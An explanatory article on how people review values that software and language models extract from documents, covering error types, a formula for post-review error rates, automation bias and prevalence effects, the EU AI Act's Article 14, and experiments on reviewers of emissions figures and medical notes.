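# Designing interfaces for people who check machine-extracted data values

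## What a reviewer of extracted values does and how to score it

Data extraction means taking facts from documents written for human readers, such as invoices, ultrasound reports, journal articles and annual reports, and entering them in database fields. Clerks and research assistants used to do all of this by hand. Software now does much of it, often with a large language model (a program that can answer questions about a text), and a person then checks the result. An *extracted value* is the content the software puts in one field, such as a date, an amount or a sample size. The *source* is the document, page, table or image the value came from. The *reviewer* is the person who accepts, rejects or corrects the value.

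Several fields expect a person to check extracted data. In evidence synthesis, researchers pool the results of many clinical trials. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, describe a tradition of several people finding and double-checking the key details of each study, and conclude that the language models they tested cannot replace it. Clinical registries, databases of patients with a given condition, need similar work. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, propose having a model draft the 185 fields they want from each endometriosis ultrasound report and a person check the ones that take clinical judgement. In finance and company reporting, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scope3Trace*, note that projects extracting emissions figures often add manual checking, and complain about its cost.

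### One number, from page to database

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. One table, for the Zurich department store Jelmoli, has columns for 2019 and 2020 and rows that follow the "scopes" of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own operations, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers those from the rest of the value chain, such as business travel. Suppose a database should include Jelmoli's Scope 3 emissions for 2020, which the table lists as 533 tonnes.

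The system that Zheng and colleagues built processes a value in several steps before anyone sees it on a screen. Optical character recognition (OCR) first turns the page into plain text, and a language model picks out the pages that deal with emissions. The software then rebuilds the table by working out which number belongs under which heading. Hand-written rules standardize the number format and units and match the company's wording to a standard category. Finally, the software attaches the source passage to the value and checks the value against it. On a test set of 200 reports, the system's exact-match score for emissions totals was 0.96. Without the table-rebuilding step, the score fell to 0.75, so accuracy depends heavily on keeping rows and columns straight.

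In Beck and colleagues' study, the reviewer's screen had a sentence at the top stating that the 2020 Scope 3 emissions were 533 "according to the AI", and asked whether this was correct. Below it were the table, two buttons and a short list of rules for what counts as a valid figure. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without an AI, so that they could control the errors. To check the value, a reviewer has to find the Scope 3 row, follow it across to 2020, compare the two numbers and make sure that the figure meets the rules. Accepting the value sends 533 into the database, while correcting it sends the reviewer's number instead. Rejecting it without a correction only marks it as wrong, so somebody still has to supply the right one. Only half of the participants had to type in a replacement when they chose "incorrect".

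### How an extracted value can be wrong

The machine may misread a digit, writing 583 for 533, or misplace a decimal point. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the vendor LlamaIndex for document-reading software, classes a changed number as a critical error and takes at least ten points out of 100 off the page's score. The best of the 44 configurations tested scored 90.1 in November 2026. That isn't a percentage of correct values, but it suggests that good software still makes mistakes that matter.

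The value may also be a real number taken from the wrong place. If the field contains 869, the machine has taken Jelmoli's figure for 2019. *OCR or Not?* (2026) reports a similar error in a business document, where the software returned a quantity of 12 from a neighbouring row instead of the correct 3. Bad OCR is one cause, but it can't be the only one. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models tables as clean text, and the models still mixed up columns and skipped rows. On one set of table questions, 14.0% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, contained an error of this kind. Explicitly instructing the model not to miscite or omit anything reduced that only to 12.5%. The study tested fairly small models, and within the Qwen3 family the larger ones made these errors less often.

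A wrong unit or definition is harder to see. The field might hold 533 with the unit "kilograms", or a figure that covers one building when the database should record the whole company. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025), which concerns bandgaps (an electronic property of materials), keeps a separate error class for numbers that do appear in the paper but measure something other than a bandgap. A reviewer can't catch this kind of error by matching digits and needs to know what the field means. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of the errors in digits and 31% of the errors that involved a definition.

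Some extracted values have no support in the source, such as a Scope 3 figure for 2018 when the only source is a table that starts in 2019. *ExtractBench* (2026) uses the word "hallucination" only for this case, where the machine fills a field that should be empty.

The opposite mistake is to leave a value out. In another example from *OCR or Not?*, the document had the delivery note number 4578 and the machine returned an empty field. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak found that omissions made up 87.8% of roughly 22,000 errors in data extracted from clinical trials. Wrong values made up 10.3%, overly vague ones 1.2% and wrong units 0.7%. The models they tested (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and Grok-3) are old, and the mix of errors surely depends on the model and the prompt. Prompts that named the medical outcomes of interest raised the share of values found by about 15 percentage points on average.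 Omissions are hard to review because there is no value on the screen to compare with the document. An empty field may be correct, if the company never reported the figure, and the only way to find out is to search the document. Reviewers won't do that search if their queue contains only filled fields.

### Why range checks catch few of these

A range check rejects any value outside set limits. It is easy to add, so most people would try it first. It will stop a figure of 533 million but let through 583 and 869. Tightening the limits around last year's figure doesn't catch 869, because 869 is last year's figure. The check also misses a mix-up between kilograms and tonnes if the digits stay the same.

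Other rules do somewhat better. A rule that the three scopes must add up to the reported total will flag 869, if someone has also extracted the total correctly. Searching the source text for the number will catch most invented values, but not 869, because it appears in the table. And if the OCR has misread 533 as 583, a search of the OCR text will wrongly confirm 583.

Li, Deslandes and colleagues tested three locally run models on 49 ultrasound reports. The best model got 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of numeric fields right, and its errors there were mostly mechanical ones that rules can find, such as a bad format or a measurement not split into its parts. It got 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of categorical fields right. In those fields it made errors such as overlooking a "no" or putting a clinical term in the wrong category, and the output was still well formed. The errors left for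 a reviewer after the rules have run therefore tend to be plausible values.

### Scoring the decisions

However complicated the screen, each decision to accept or reject a value falls into one of four cells.

| | The extracted value is right | The extracted value is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Correct value kept | Missed error |
| Reviewer rejects it | False rejection | Detected error |

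The *detection rate* is the share of wrong values that the reviewer marks as wrong. Beck and colleagues use its complement, the share of wrong values the reviewer misses, which they call undercorrection. They call false rejection overcorrection.

The table's two columns need separate scores, because the overall percentage of correct decisions depends heavily on how many errors there were to find. If 5% of the values are wrong, someone who clicks "accept" every time without looking is right 95% of the time. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, where four of the seven scored values were wrong, the same person would have been right 43% of the time.

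What the owner of the database wants to know is how many wrong values remain at the end. Let *e* be the error prevalence, meaning the share of values that are wrong before review. Let *d* be the detection rate, and let *f* be the share of correct values that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduced. *f* is usually smaller than the rate of false rejection, because a reviewer who rejects a correct value of 533, looks again and types 533 has wasted time but left the value correct.

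The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every detected error properly. Here it is for 1,000 values, with a reviewer who detects 75% of errors and spoils 1% of correct values:

| Per 1,000 values | *e* = 5% | *e* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct values spoiled | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 22 | 12.4 |

Review removes more than half of the errors made by the weaker extraction software. When the same person reviews the better software's output in the same way, the number of wrong values rises from 10 to about 12, so the database would have been more accurate without the review. This happens because the reviewer has only 10 wrong values to fix but 990 correct ones that could be changed by mistake.

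Review lowers the error rate only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this reviewer, the break-even point is an error prevalence of about 1.3%. Below that, better detection hardly helps. If the machine left 10 wrong values in 1,000, a reviewer who caught all of them but spoiled 1% of the correct values would leave 9.9 wrong. At that prevalence, the way to improve review is to lower *f*.

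A value of 1% for *f* may be realistic, though it probably varies a lot from task to task. In Li, Deslandes and colleagues' study, the research assistant who filled in the fields by hand got 98.4% of them right. Most of the mistakes were data-entry slips, such as reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but not splitting it across three fields. Filling in a blank form is a different task from reviewing a full one, so the 1.6% error rate is not an estimate of *f*, but it does show that trained people enter wrong values at a rate close to 1%.

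If the reviewer fixes only nine in ten of the detected errors properly, about 26 errors remain in the first case instead of 22. But review may also be more useful than it looks from a plain count of errors, which gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrong invoice total. If review removes serious errors and adds trivial ones, 12 wrong values could be better than 10.

Extraction accuracy alone therefore can't show whether review is worthwhile. A vendor that advertises 99% correct fields has given the buyer *e*, but the buyer still needs *d* and *f*. To measure them, someone has to establish the right answers for a sample of values independently of the review, as Beck and colleagues did with expert annotations, and then count both kinds of mistake.

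### Automation bias, complacency and Article 14

*Automation bias* means following a machine's output when available evidence contradicts it, or failing to act because the machine did not prompt action. A reviewer makes the first error by accepting 869 with the 2020 column in plain view, and the second by passing over a wrongly empty field. *Complacency* means checking a machine's output less than its reliability warrants, such as by approving a batch without opening the source.

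The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets human overseers stay aware that they may rely on the output too heavily or without thinking, and lets them disregard, override or reverse it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of high-risk systems, including credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it probably wouldn't apply to a program that copies totals off invoices. It is less clear whether it would apply to an extraction step inside a credit-scoring system.

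As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

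Awareness is a modest requirement, and a provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual meets it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Article 14 calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but does not specify what makes a tool appropriate.

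## Why reviewers accept wrong values

The AI Act relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't seem to be enough. In the best-known experiments, researchers told people that the machine could be wrong and that they had to check it, but many still followed its wrong advice. Psychologists have several explanations, which call for different review screens, because a reviewer who never opened the source needs different help from one who opened it and missed the contradiction.

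Very little of this research involves extracted data. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated space capsule, searched pictures of luggage or compared photographs of faces, so applying each result to a review screen is partly guesswork.

### Attention goes elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Researchers had usually treated the two separately. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who has watched a machine get everything right has a decent reason to turn to other tasks, and because nothing bad happens while the machine keeps working, the habit grows. If this is right, a person who checks invoices between phone calls should be more complacent than one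 who only checks invoices.

Psychologists divide automation bias into commission errors (following wrong output) and omission errors (missing what the machine didn't flag). *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) showed that training can reduce omission errors without reducing commission errors. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process with a system that sounded alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they didn't check the diagnoses any better and made no fewer commission errors.

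So people may learn to distrust one function of a machine at a time. A reviewer who has learned from experience that fields can be wrongly empty might search the document for missing values and still accept 869, Jelmoli's figure for the wrong year. But with only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. A fault without an alarm also eventually shows up on the gauges, whereas a wrongly empty field stays empty.

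Automation bias doesn't appear in every study. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies of AI recommendations that found it and four that didn't, though their list of nine includes one paper twice. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the crowd workers had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. That's plausible, but most of the studies that found bias also involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check.

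It is also unclear which group reviewers of extracted data belong to. In two of the studies that found bias, participants had medical or other expertise but did work outside their usual job, such as labelling medical articles by topic, which seems a lot like data extraction.

### Looking at the source without noticing

Complacent reviewers accept wrong values because they don't look at the evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people can also follow the machine after looking at evidence that contradicts it.

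In their first experiment, 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, while the other 14 had to work it out alone. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. They had trained the students for hours and told them explicitly to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

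The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students with the aid followed. The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid got it right. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

The timing suggests that students who missed the error didn't notice the contradiction, rather than noticing it and deciding to trust the aid. They spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right, while students who caught the error spent longer than they had before.

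The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this more directly. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four couldn't recall them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Only one student remembered all the contradicting data, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

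Five people is a very small group, and some might have noticed the low reading and then misremembered it to fit their decision. The timing in the first experiment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The task was also harder than most data checking. A student had to know what several readings meant in combination, while a reviewer often only has to see that 583 isn't 533. But the students judged at most a couple of dozen diagnoses, and a reviewer may see hundreds of values in a day. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits develop over months or years at work, which a laboratory can't reproduce. The effect could be weaker or stronger on a review screen. Either way, a record of the reviewer opening the source page is poor evidence that they compared the value with it.

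### Rare errors

If the extraction software is good, most values in the queue are right, and people tend to miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made this "prevalence effect" widely known in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In a later replication, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did.

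People could miss rare targets because they get worse at telling them apart from everything else, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Applied to a reviewer, let *H* be the detection rate and *F* the rate of false rejection. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

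sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well the person can tell wrong values from right ones. The criterion measures how reluctant the person is to say "wrong".

In the replication, false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4% of the pictures without a target. Putting the average rates into the formulas gives a sensitivity of 2.26 when targets were common and 2.40 when they were rare, while the criterion rises from 0.93 to 1.45. People could see the difference about as well when targets were rare, but were less willing to report one.

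When targets are rare, people usually become more inclined to answer "absent", with no clear change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations towards "absent" when targets were rare. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero. The true criterion shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the most extreme effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published.

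The shift is defensible. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 extracted values are wrong. A reviewer with the rates from the rare-target condition would miss six errors and reject about four correct values. With the rates from the common-target condition, the reviewer would miss about four errors and reject 20 correct values, which is two more errors found but 16 more false rejections. However, the shift means that *d* (the detection rate) and *f* (the share of correct values spoiled) aren't fixed properties of a reviewer. If better software makes errors rarer, both will probably fall.

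Some findings fit this account less well. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets when targets were rare, but their false alarms didn't change. A shift in the criterion should have affected both, although there may have been too few false alarms to detect a change. Sometimes people simply get so used to pressing "absent" that they press it too quickly, and reviewers could easily develop the same habit with "Accept".

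Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of extracted data seldom get such feedback, so the problem may be smaller for them than laboratory results suggest. The effect can even reverse when people sort ambiguous items without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, they start to put more borderline cases into it. A reviewer who hardly ever finds a real error might therefore begin to reject values over trivial differences in wording.

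Checking a value against its source is more like comparing two faces than searching a suitcase. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports Papesh and Goldinger's finding that people missed nearly 50% of mismatched faces when 10% of the pairs were mismatches, and 25% when half were. Papesh and Goldinger gave their participants feedback. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave none and showed 78 people an AI's verdict with each pair. Rare mismatches made these participants more inclined to answer "match" but didn't significantly lower their accuracy. This is weak evidence that rarity doesn't affect accuracy, because one of the two blocks with rare mismatches contained only four mismatches and the other only two.

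Reviewers may also be more likely to miss kinds of error that they rarely see. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at finding misread digits may still overlook a figure in the wrong unit if that error occurs twice a year.

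None of these experiments shows how large the effect is when a reviewer compares one number with one highlighted cell. In a visual search, people also have to decide when to stop looking. Reviewers make that decision when the source is a long document with no link to the right place, or when the field is empty.

### Anchoring on the value already shown

Anchoring means starting a judgement from a number already given and adjusting too little from it. A reviewer who sees 869 before opening Jelmoli's table may look for 869, find it and stop. This is easier than checking whether 869 is the value for Scope 3 emissions in 2020, though looking up that value would have taken no longer.

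In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 94 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In three of the four blocks they also saw an AI's verdict, which was right about 93% of the time. They did better overall with the AI, but when its verdict was wrong, they did worse than their average without it. Some of that drop may be due to the photographs themselves, because only 14 pairs came with a wrong verdict, and pairs that the software misjudges may be hard for people too. Manzey and colleagues' experiment makes a fairer comparison, because students with and without the aid worked on the same fault.

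An earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, described by Kokje and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing the answer. The AI's correct verdicts improved people's accuracy even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. Apparently, people can't choose to disregard an answer once they have seen it. Order also seems to matter. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

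Face matching is a hard perceptual judgement, and people working unaided have error rates of 10% to 20% even in good conditions. Reading 533 in a clean table is easy, and a wrong number on the screen probably does little harm if the reviewer looks at the right cell. The experiments also showed the photographs side by side, so they couldn't test whether a displayed value sends people to the wrong cell, which may be the bigger danger in data checking.

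Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, warns that even when an AI only highlights the key passage in a journal article and leaves the data extraction to a researcher, the researcher may give the highlighted text priority over the rest of the article. This is a hypothesis, as the paper is a commentary with no new data.

### The cost of checking

People also check less when checking takes more work. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis needed two, and 93.1% when it needed three or four. They completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart.

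Over the session, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they kept opening nearly all of the essential ones, so not all of the effort they saved came from carelessness. Experienced reviewers do much the same when they go straight to the right row of a familiar form.

Correcting a value also takes effort, usually more than accepting it. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, accepting the aid's diagnosis saved work for 14 of the students, because the aid then carried out the whole repair. On the hardest faults, these students skipped more of the checking steps than the other aided students. Yet five of the 14 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 13 of the other 28, so the extra shortcuts didn't produce more errors. The groups were small and each person received only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment can't settle whether skipping more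 checks would lead to more errors in the long run.

The faults that took more steps to check were also more complicated, which makes it hard to separate effort from difficulty. The fall of 6.5 percentage points is also small. But these were paid volunteers in a two-day experiment, and a reviewer with 2,000 fields to clear before a deadline has far more reason to skimp on checking.

### Experience, trust and training

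Expertise probably counters some of the reasons reviewers accept wrong values, but not others. Macnamara cites research in which people with more knowledge of a field relied less on decision aids. Such people should also be better at noticing that a number measures the wrong thing. But expertise doesn't seem to stop people from missing errors because they are rare, since knowing what a wrong value looks like doesn't make a person expect one. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare.

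Telling people how reliable the machine is has surprisingly little effect on their accuracy. Kokje and colleagues told participants that the same AI was 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in a third. Participants' accuracy didn't differ reliably between the blocks. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, a single early failure lowered students' trust ratings of the aid, which slowly recovered as it got things right, but their checking stayed thorough throughout. A survey that asks reviewers how much they trust the software may therefore be a poor measure of how well they check it.

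Reminding reviewers that they are accountable could backfire. Macnamara cites a study in which people who felt more responsible for the outcome relied more on an algorithm. Macnamara also warns of the opposite problem, in which people reject AI output that is better than their own. On a review screen, this would lead reviewers to reject correct values.

The most encouraging result on training comes from the same experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Half of the 88 students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail (20.4%). Both groups had received the warning, so experiencing a failure made the difference. Planted errors are meant to give reviewers the same experience. But the sessions lasted two hours at most, and Bahner and colleagues' results suggest the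 lesson may apply only to the kind of failure people have experienced.

### What each mechanism predicts for a review screen

| Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Divided attention | Reviewers who juggle other tasks open the source less often and detect fewer errors. Practice at finding missing values does little for the detection of wrong ones. |
| Looking without noticing | A screen that shows the source gets reviewers to look, but detection improves less than looking does. Asking them to take something from the source should help more. |
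| Rare errors | As the software improves, the detection rate and false rejections both fall. Raising the error prevalence raises both. |
| Anchoring | Hiding the value until reviewers have recorded their own improves detection, mostly in fields that need a search or a judgement. |
| Effort | Detection improves as the source gets easier to reach. If rejecting a value takes more work than accepting it, the detection rate and false rejections both fall. |

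Several of these mechanisms can produce the same scores. For example, reviewers may miss more errors and reject fewer correct values because errors have become rarer or because the reject button has become more tedious to use. An experiment that changes only one of these can distinguish the two explanations. Recording whether reviewers opened the source and how long they spent on it also helps. Divided attention and laborious checking should make reviewers open the source less, whereas those who look at it without noticing the error open it as usual and spend no extra time on the wrong values.

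## How many errors reviewers miss when they check AI extractions

Very few experiments count the mistakes people make when they check extracted data. Two that do are Beck and colleagues' study of emissions figures and a study of medical notes. Two more recent studies, in systematic reviews and cancer research, addressed a different question by comparing AI-assisted work with unassisted work, and their results were more favorable.

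### Emissions figures on a single screen

Beck and colleagues gave participants three screens of instructions and two worked examples, then asked them to check ten suggested values against ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, because they used the first three to shape participants' impression of the AI. Four of the seven scored values were wrong. Each table was on the same screen as the suggested value, so participants didn't have to search for the source.

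Participants caught about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, such as a neighbouring year or scope, 82% of digit errors, and 31% of values that broke a rule for valid figures. A figure breaks the rules if, for example, it covers only some of a company's sites or is a percentage. If the four wrong values were one of each type (wrong year, wrong scope, wrong digit, broken rule), participants caught about two-thirds of them on average.

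People also rejected correct values because they didn't know the relevant definitions. The suggested value for BlackBerry was right, but people had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognize this. Only 21% answered correctly.

Across the seven tables, people made the right decision about two-thirds of the time. Clicking "incorrect" on every screen would have been right 57% of the time. People scored poorly for a task where the answer was visible, although the two hardest tables account for much of the low score.

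It is hard to say how well these rates apply to a real review queue. More than half of the scored values were wrong, far more than any usable software would produce, and research on rare errors suggests that people would catch a smaller share of the errors if only 2% of values were wrong. But the participants were online workers who earned £1.95 for the task and mostly knew nothing about emissions accounting. Trained reviewers should be much better at catching definition errors, though they may be no better at catching wrong digits.

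A supervisor couldn't have spotted the bad decisions from the time spent on them. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong value and 55 on a correct one, and they took equally long whether or not they judged it correctly. A person's total time had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. In a regression that adjusted for other characteristics, slower people were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values.

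### Correction effort, pay and attitudes

Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked a value as wrong. Beck and colleagues stress in their preprint's abstract that this requirement made people accept more errors, but it also made them reject fewer correct values. In the results section, they report overall accuracy of 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a small but statistically significant difference. Once the regression adjusted for participants' characteristics, accuracy no longer differed, while the drop in false rejections remained.

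Beck and colleagues again report fewer corrections and more accepted errors in the abstract of the journal version (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026), and they leave out accuracy. A reader of either abstract could easily conclude that compulsory corrections make the data worse, but the experiment did not show that.

The arithmetic shows how much the abstracts omit. With four wrong values and three right ones, and with *d* for the detection rate and *F* for the rate of false rejection,

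accuracy = [4*d* + 3(1 − *F*)] / 7

If accuracy rose by two percentage points while *d* fell, *F* must have fallen by about five points or more. The typing requirement therefore made people more reluctant to say "wrong", which resembles the criterion shift that psychologists see when targets are rare.

Beck and colleagues favour the obvious explanation, laziness. But typing the right figure also forces people to go back to the table and find it, and some of them may then have discovered that the machine was right. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for design because a second look would also help keep people from replacing correct values with wrong ones.

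Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A missed error stays in the database, while a false rejection often wastes only a minute of someone's time. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the values and another could correct the ones they flag, so that marking a value wrong takes no more work than marking it correct. That makes sense where missed errors do serious harm, though it means paying two people to read the same table.

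The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the others. The difference had no meaningful effect on how they judged the next seven. In Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule simulation, however, an early failure of the aid seemed to protect students against a wrong diagnosis later. The two results may not conflict. People who overlooked the three early errors had no reason to become suspicious, and everyone soon got four more wrong suggestions anyway. Manzey and colleagues' aid worked correctly for most of the session, so students who hadn't seen it fail had no warning that it could.

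A bonus had no clear effect either. The researchers offered half of the participants £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, which is worth about 7.5 pence to an average participant. Beck and colleagues say this may have been too little, but they also suspect that people were already trying and the task was hard. People who don't know how to count emissions from electricity won't learn it from being offered a bonus. We can't infer much from this result about salaried reviewers whose manager looks at their error rates.

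A week before the task, some of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The less they liked AI, the more errors they caught, the more correct values they rejected, and the more accurate they were overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Hiring sceptics on this basis would be premature. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey, and nobody can randomly assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their scores. More importantly, wrong values outnumbered right ones, which favoured suspicious reviewers. In a queue where 98% of the values are right, the sceptics' extra false rejections could easily outweigh the extra errors they catch. Beck and colleagues' warning about people who check their own systems seems sounder. AI researchers tend to think well of AI and may therefore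 overlook its mistakes.

The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion from the machine, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to the machine's answer and how many to the difficulty of the tables.

### Medical notes with the answers filled in

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) did include such a group in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They recruited 18 people they call clinicians, although 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students. Participants had to mark every medical concept in a set of hospital notes and give each one a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC", for example, "carbo" is the drug carboplatin and "TNBC" is triple-negative breast cancer. Each person worked for about eight hours, much longer than in most experiments of this kind.

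In the part of the study closest to data review, software had marked and labelled about three-quarters of the concepts. It marked the right words every time, but roughly 15% of its labels were wrong. Participants could accept an annotation with one click, change its label or delete it. For comparison, three people worked from notes with no annotations. Five received extra annotations on words that should not have had any. Another group saw flags on low-confidence labels, but the flags made no noticeable difference.

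People accepted more than 99% of the annotations that were entirely right. The median participant caught 83% of the wrong labels and accepted the other 17%. This is a good result, and much better than that of the online workers.

Individual reviewers varied widely around the median. One person accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%. In the earlier part of the study, where nothing was pre-filled, the person who accepted 58% had scored above average for their group, and the person who accepted 8% had scored below average. If that pattern holds more widely, testing how well people extract data by themselves is a poor way to choose reviewers.

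The wrong labels that people accepted tended to share a word with the text. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software proposed "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient with apical ballooning, a heart condition. The screen showed each label's category, and the definition was one click away. As with the emissions figures, people were much better at noticing mismatched characters than mismatched meanings.

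The five people who received extra annotations kept a third of them. Some of these made no sense, such as "medical conditions. Exam", which runs from the end of one sentence into the next. Two of the five kept it, although nobody in the other groups marked those words, so people evidently approve annotations that they would not make themselves.

An earlier stage of the study tested a milder kind of help. Participants marked the words themselves and then saw a list of ten possible labels, with a search box in case none was right. For seven people, the researchers removed the right label from the list in a quarter of the less obvious cases. In those cases, the seven found and correctly labelled 53% of the concepts on average, compared with 76% for everyone else. Some chose a similar but wrong label, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. They knew how to search, and did so 82% of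 the time for the kinds of concept that the list usually got wrong, but 73% of the time when they expected the list to be right. A drop-down menu of alternatives on a review screen could have the same effect.

Pre-filling saved less time than participants thought. When the pre-filled annotation was correct, they chose the label in a median of 5 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for people who started without one. When the label was wrong, they were about 5 seconds slower than people who started without one. Based on these figures, pre-filling stops saving time once more than about two in seven labels are wrong. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians and averages.

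### What the machine leaves out

Participants who started with pre-filled annotations also found fewer of the concepts that the software had left out. They found a median of 58%, compared with 74% for those who started with notes without annotations.

A comparison with three people would be weak evidence by itself, but Levy and colleagues also compared each participant with their own earlier work. On concepts of the same kind, people given pre-filled notes did 12% worse than before on average, while people given blank notes did 4% better. Only one person with pre-filled notes improved.

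The difference between blank and pre-filled notes was largest for terms of several words. People found 64% of these terms in blank notes and 31% in pre-filled notes. Everyone with a blank note marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the right side of the heart, but fewer than half of those with a pre-filled note did, perhaps because a box around part of a phrase makes the whole phrase look already marked.

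The participants were unaware of this. All of them said that the pre-filled annotations made it easier to find the remaining concepts. One wrote that they had "made sure to double check" for unmarked passages, but their score had fallen from 63% to 37%. Asking reviewers whether they looked for missing values is therefore a nearly useless way to check whether they found them.

Omissions are harder to catch than wrong values. Reviewers have no extracted value to compare with the document, so they have to search it and decide for themselves when to stop. Screen recordings from the study show that some of the fastest participants dealt with all the pre-filled annotations first and then scanned the rest of the note, which probably looked almost done by then.

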